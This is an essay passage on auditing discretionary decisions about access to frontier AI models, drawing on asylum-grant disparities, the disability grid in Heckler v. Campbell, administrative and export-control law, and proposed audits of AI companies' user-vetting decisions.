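A rule needs a short record. The auditor reads the version in force that day, checks the number of projects, and is done.

Suppose a reviewer applying a standard refuses the five because "the risk of misuse outweighs the defensive benefit". That note states a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. A useful record would list the facts the reviewer considered, the reasons for the decision, and earlier decisions about similar teams. Without the earlier decisions, the auditor can only judge whether the reasons are plausible, and a competent reviewer can find plausible reasons for almost any answer.

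| Form | Record an auditor needs | Errors the auditor can find |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The text in force and the facts it depends on | A wrong fact, or an unauthorized exception |
| Standard | Facts, reasons and decisions on similar applicants | A missing reason, or like cases with different outcomes |
| Secret rule | The same as for a rule, plus permission to see it | The same as for a rule, but only for auditors with clearance |
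| Safe harbor with individual review | Which route the applicant took, and the record for that route | An applicant who met the conditions but didn't get access |

An auditor can also give the file to another reviewer who doesn't know the original decision and see whether the two agree. But two reviewers who each admit 60% of applicants at random will agree 52% of the time, so an agreement rate of 60% would be only slightly better than chance.

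### How far officials differ under one standard

American asylum cases show how large the differences can be. Applicants must have a well-founded fear of persecution at home for a reason such as their religion or politics, and officials must decide whether to believe them. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analyzed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges, as well as appeals. Each regional asylum office assigned cases to its officers at random, so officers in the same office who handled many applicants from one country should have received similar mixes of strong and weak cases.

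In one office, officers granted asylum to 15% of Chinese applicants on average, but their individual rates ranged from 0% to 68%. One officer decided 273 Chinese cases and granted none. If that officer had granted asylum at the average rate, the chance of refusing all 273 would have been less than one in a billion billion. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another.

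Ramji-Nogales and colleagues counted officers as outliers if their grant rate differed from the office average by more than half of that average. By this measure, 31 of 52 officers were outliers on Chinese cases in the office with the 15% average, compared with 3 of 42 in an office that averaged 72%. The measure exaggerates the contrast because an officer in the first office became an outlier by granting more than 22.5% of cases, while no officer in the second could exceed the upper threshold of 108%. Some officers had decided only 25 Chinese cases, so luck could have affected their grant rates, but it can't explain the officer with 273 refusals.

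The office with the 72% average was much less consistent about applicants from India, for whom its officers' grant rates ranged from 3% to 88%. Because these officers worked in the same office, a general lack of training or supervision probably doesn't explain the difference. They may have disagreed about how much persecution there was in India, or how many Indian applicants were lying.

A supervisor had reviewed every officer's decision before the office released it, but large differences evidently remained, perhaps because a supervisor who reads one file at a time can find each decision reasonable. The pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. An immigration judge's sex and work history have no bearing on whether an applicant faces persecution, yet female judges granted asylum at a rate 44% higher than male judges, and judges who had worked for the immigration enforcement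 agencies granted it less often.

The appeals board was harder to audit because the Justice Department kept no statistics on individual members' decisions and did not publish most of the board's asylum rulings. The researchers could see only that the share of appeals decided in applicants' favor fell from 37% to 13% in a year, after the attorney general removed several members and let single members decide most cases. They could not tell which rate was closer to the right one.

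That uncertainty is also why they opposed quotas, which would have forced officers toward an average that might be wrong. They doubted that more detailed law would help, because officers might agree on the law and still disagree about whom to believe. They recommended more careful hiring, better training, stronger appeals, and having officials with very different grant rates hear some cases together. The disparities persisted, and ten years after its first report on them, the research group TRAC published another titled *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*.

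Access reviewers also judge strangers' honesty, so they might disagree as widely about the five maintainers' intentions. They should agree more about the rest of the application, because a reviewer can verify a library or a testing certificate much more easily than an event in a foreign prison.

### Replacing part of the judgment with a table

In *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, Taylor called the asylum findings "deja vu" because other agencies, including Social Security, had produced similar disparities. In a 1972 study that Ramji-Nogales and colleagues cite, 26 of 252 disability examiners overturned between 21% and 30% of the refusals they reviewed, while 19 overturned between 66% and 80%.

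The disability grid that the Administrative Conference thought worthwhile removed one source of inconsistency. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), a case about Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old hotel maid whose back condition had forced her to stop work. The judge who heard her claim had to decide what work she could still do and whether jobs existed for someone like her. He answered the first question from the evidence about Campbell, finding that she could do light work. For the second, he looked up her characteristics in the grid, which showed that such jobs existed, so he ruled that she was not disabled.

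Before the grid, expert witnesses testified about jobs in each case, and critics complained that these witnesses treated similar claimants differently. The Supreme Court reasoned that the number of jobs in the national economy is the same for every claimant, so the agency could determine it once. Claimants could still present evidence about their own abilities or show that the grid did not describe them accurately.

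An auditor can fully check how the judge applied the grid, and needs the judge's reasons only for the finding that Campbell could do light work. Judges can still be inconsistent in making that finding. A judge who thought Campbell could only do work sitting down would have used a different row of the grid and might have reached the opposite result.

An access program could divide its decisions in the same way. Experts could answer general questions, such as how much damage a flaw in a widely used library could do, in a published table. The reviewer would then have to give reasons only about whether these five people are honest, which is particular to them, and an auditor would know where to look for bias.

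### Legal checks on American officials

The main check on federal agencies is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It lets a court set aside a decision that is "arbitrary", "capricious" or "an abuse of discretion". In a 1983 case about car safety, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to their choice. An agency must generally defend a decision in court with the reasons it gave when it made the decision, so its lawyers cannot add new ones later.

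Courts can audit these decisions only to a limited extent. They mostly review final decisions by agencies, and only when somebody harmed by the decision sues. They also won't review a matter that Congress has left so completely to an agency that there is no legal test to apply, so the loosest standards can get the least review. The president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company might have trouble suing over an informal request from the White House.

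Other doctrines limit how much power officials have in the first place:

- **Delegation.** Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This is a weak limit. The Supreme Court hasn't struck down a federal statute for giving an agency too much discretion since 1935, and a law that told officials to restrict models "that threaten public safety" would probably survive.
- **Major questions.** An agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic and political importance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the government would need new legislation to license frontier models.
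- **Statutory meaning.** In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old practice of accepting agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

*Loper Bright* would help a developer argue that export law doesn't cover a model's answers. If a statute clearly let officials choose trusted partners, the ruling would be much less help to a rejected hospital that thought they had chosen badly. Judges would check whether the officials had stayed within the statute and given adequate reasons, but would not choose the partners themselves.

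Mark and Scher support licensing but warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. An agency that has to publish a proposal, answer comments and defend itself in court is easier to hold to account, but it could finish after the model it was worried about is out of date.

### Why export controls mostly escape review

The June ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export controls, where most of these checks do not apply. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's public-comment requirements, hearing procedures and judicial-review provisions. Anthropic could probably still have argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it couldn't have made the usual claim that the department's reasoning was poor.

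One exception covers penalties. A company that ignored the license requirement would be entitled to a hearing before the department fined it, but a company that obeyed, as Anthropic did, has no right to a hearing. The section also requires the president to notify two congressional committees of the reasons for amending the export regulations before doing so. A letter to one company doesn't amend the regulations, so officials can probably avoid this duty too.

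The Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for certain activities, and has done so fairly regularly to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The government did not publish the legal basis for its letter to Anthropic. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter named the two models but did not specify which controlled items their answers might contain. Even an auditor with the whole letter would therefore have no test to check the decision against.

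### A licensing law without standards

In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court explained why the lack of a standard for decisions is a problem even if officials must give reasons. Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, required newspapers to get an annual permit for coin-operated racks on public property. The mayor could refuse a permit, as long as he stated why, or grant it with any conditions he considered "necessary and reasonable". The *Plain Dealer* sued without applying for a permit.

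The Court ruled for the newspaper by four votes to three. It reasoned that without standards, officials can easily make up a justification afterward or keep changing their criteria, which leaves their decisions "effectively unreviewable". It also worried that an editor who needs a permit every year might praise the mayor, or avoid criticizing him, and so never be refused. In that case no court would have a decision to overturn. The Court found that a duty to state reasons and quick access to a judge were not enough to fix this.

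A developer that depends on officials' goodwill for each new model is in much the same position as the editor. But the Court limited its ruling to laws closely connected with expression. The businesses in its coal mining, railroad and dairy examples had to challenge a particular decision instead of the law as a whole.

It's unclear which side of this line AI falls on. Mark and Scher think the Constitution's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms and the text people produce with it, but not its weights. If courts treated a licensing system as a restraint on speech, the government might have to set clear standards, decide promptly, give applicants access to the courts, and bear the burden of justifying each refusal. The published hacking test in the earlier example would meet the requirement for clear standards much more easily than "a national security risk" would.

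### Confining, structuring and checking discretion

Courts review only a small share of official decisions. The law professor Kenneth Culp Davis studied the rest in *Discretionary Justice* (1969), and wanted to remove only unnecessary discretion. He distinguished between confining discretion (setting its outer limits), structuring it (controlling how officials use it within those limits), and checking it (having someone else review the result).

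| Method | Possible use for trusted partners | What Executive Order 14409 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Confining | Officials may choose only organizations that defend listed kinds of infrastructure | A broad purpose and no definition |
| Structuring | Officials publish criteria and reasons, and follow earlier decisions | No duty to publish them |
| Checking | A separate body reviews refusals | No outside review and no enforceable rights |

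Davis thought officials could publish hypothetical cases, with answers and reasons, before they were able to write a complete rule. For example, an agency might state that it would give access to a rural hospital with one trained security engineer, but not to a hospital with none. An auditor could then ask why a real decision differed from the published example.

Davis also warned that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". A reviewer who makes an exception for the maintainers with 9,000 dependent projects may be acting sensibly. But if the reviewer makes no exception for a similar team, an auditor who checks only that team's refusal will find that it followed the rule. The auditor also has to look at the exceptions and ask who else could have had one.

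The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside has the expertise and authority to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. For users, it recommends that NIST, the government's standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what organizations do.

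The research centers already work in secure facilities, so they could check a classified threshold without revealing it. They don't depend on money from the developers, but they are less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. Under the proposal, federal agencies would also keep the final decision, so an assessor could report an error but not correct it.

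Even the government's existing testers may be losing some independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to one of its offices. Political officials may have good reasons to want test results early, but if they can also influence those results, the tests no longer provide a check on their decisions.

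### What critics fear and what they have shown

Critics fear that officials will use access to reward allies and punish opponents. The Center for American Progress imagines a president blocking one company's model while allowing one from a rival in which his family has invested. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that officials could use reviews and export controls to discipline companies as well as to protect safety.

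Large AI companies may also prefer discretionary standards. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that a company confident of its influence can gain more by shaping officials' choices than from a comprehensive law. It cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which advised companies to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. This advice is sensible when there are no criteria to meet, but it favors companies that already have contacts at the agencies.

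These critics have shown that favoritism is possible and that the feud over military use gave officials a motive to punish Anthropic. They haven't shown that officials admitted a particular organization as a favor or refused one out of spite. Because so few records are public, the lack of proof is weak evidence about whether either happened.

Better records would help auditors more with decisions about users than with decisions about models, because bias is easier to detect across many cases. Suppose officials normally admit half of all similar applicants, but admit 14 of 20 whose owners gave money to the president's party. That could be luck, since an unbiased process would admit at least 14 of 20 about 6% of the time. If they admitted 140 of 200, luck would be a very poor explanation. There may never be 200 frontier models to compare, so auditors of decisions about which models to cover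 need good reasons from officials in each case.

The administration denies that it approves releases. If that is accurate, a hospital that can't get a model has no government decision to challenge and has to ask the developer. The developer could reply that it had consulted the government. A record of who proposed each partner, who objected and who made the final choice would show which of them was responsible.

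Congress could demand such records. The Center for American Progress reported in August that several senators had written to the administration for information about its framework, and called for hearings. The framework remained unpublished, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). But secrecy doesn't have to prevent an audit. Investigators with clearance could examine the list of trusted partners and publish only the number of decisions that lacked a recorded reason.

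### Who audits the companies

Like due process, the Administrative Procedure Act binds only the government. If Anthropic or OpenAI denies a firm access, the firm mostly has to rely on terms that the AI company wrote. The newer checks on AI companies come from a voluntary agreement and a few state laws.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, sets a December deadline for hiring outside auditors. Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to meet the deadline and to form internal safety teams. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. User vetting could count as an internal control, but the announced commitments do not specifically require anyone to review decisions to admit or refuse users. Each company would also choose its own auditor, and no court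 can enforce the agreement.

| Check | What it requires | Review of eligibility decisions |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Safety teams and outside auditors | Not specified in the announced commitments |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | No |
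| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No specific requirement reported |

The Illinois law comes closest to an outside check. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. If a developer's safety framework promises to vet users, an auditor might test whether the developer does so. The California law could also help indirectly, because an employee who saw the company give dangerous users access might be able to report it without losing their job.

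All of these measures are mainly about safety. An auditor looking for catastrophic risks has much more reason to investigate an attacker Anthropic admitted than five honest maintainers it turned away. The auditor could also miss that a company had refused a competitor's security team for commercial reasons, since refusals rarely make a safety record look worse.

An audit of eligibility decisions would need to sample both admissions and refusals. The auditor could take 50 of each at random, remove the applicants' names where possible, and have experienced reviewers decide the cases again. The auditor could then compare how often the reviewers disagreed with the company about its large customers, its competitors and everyone else. The company would first have to record its reasons for every refusal, even if it never sent them to the applicant.
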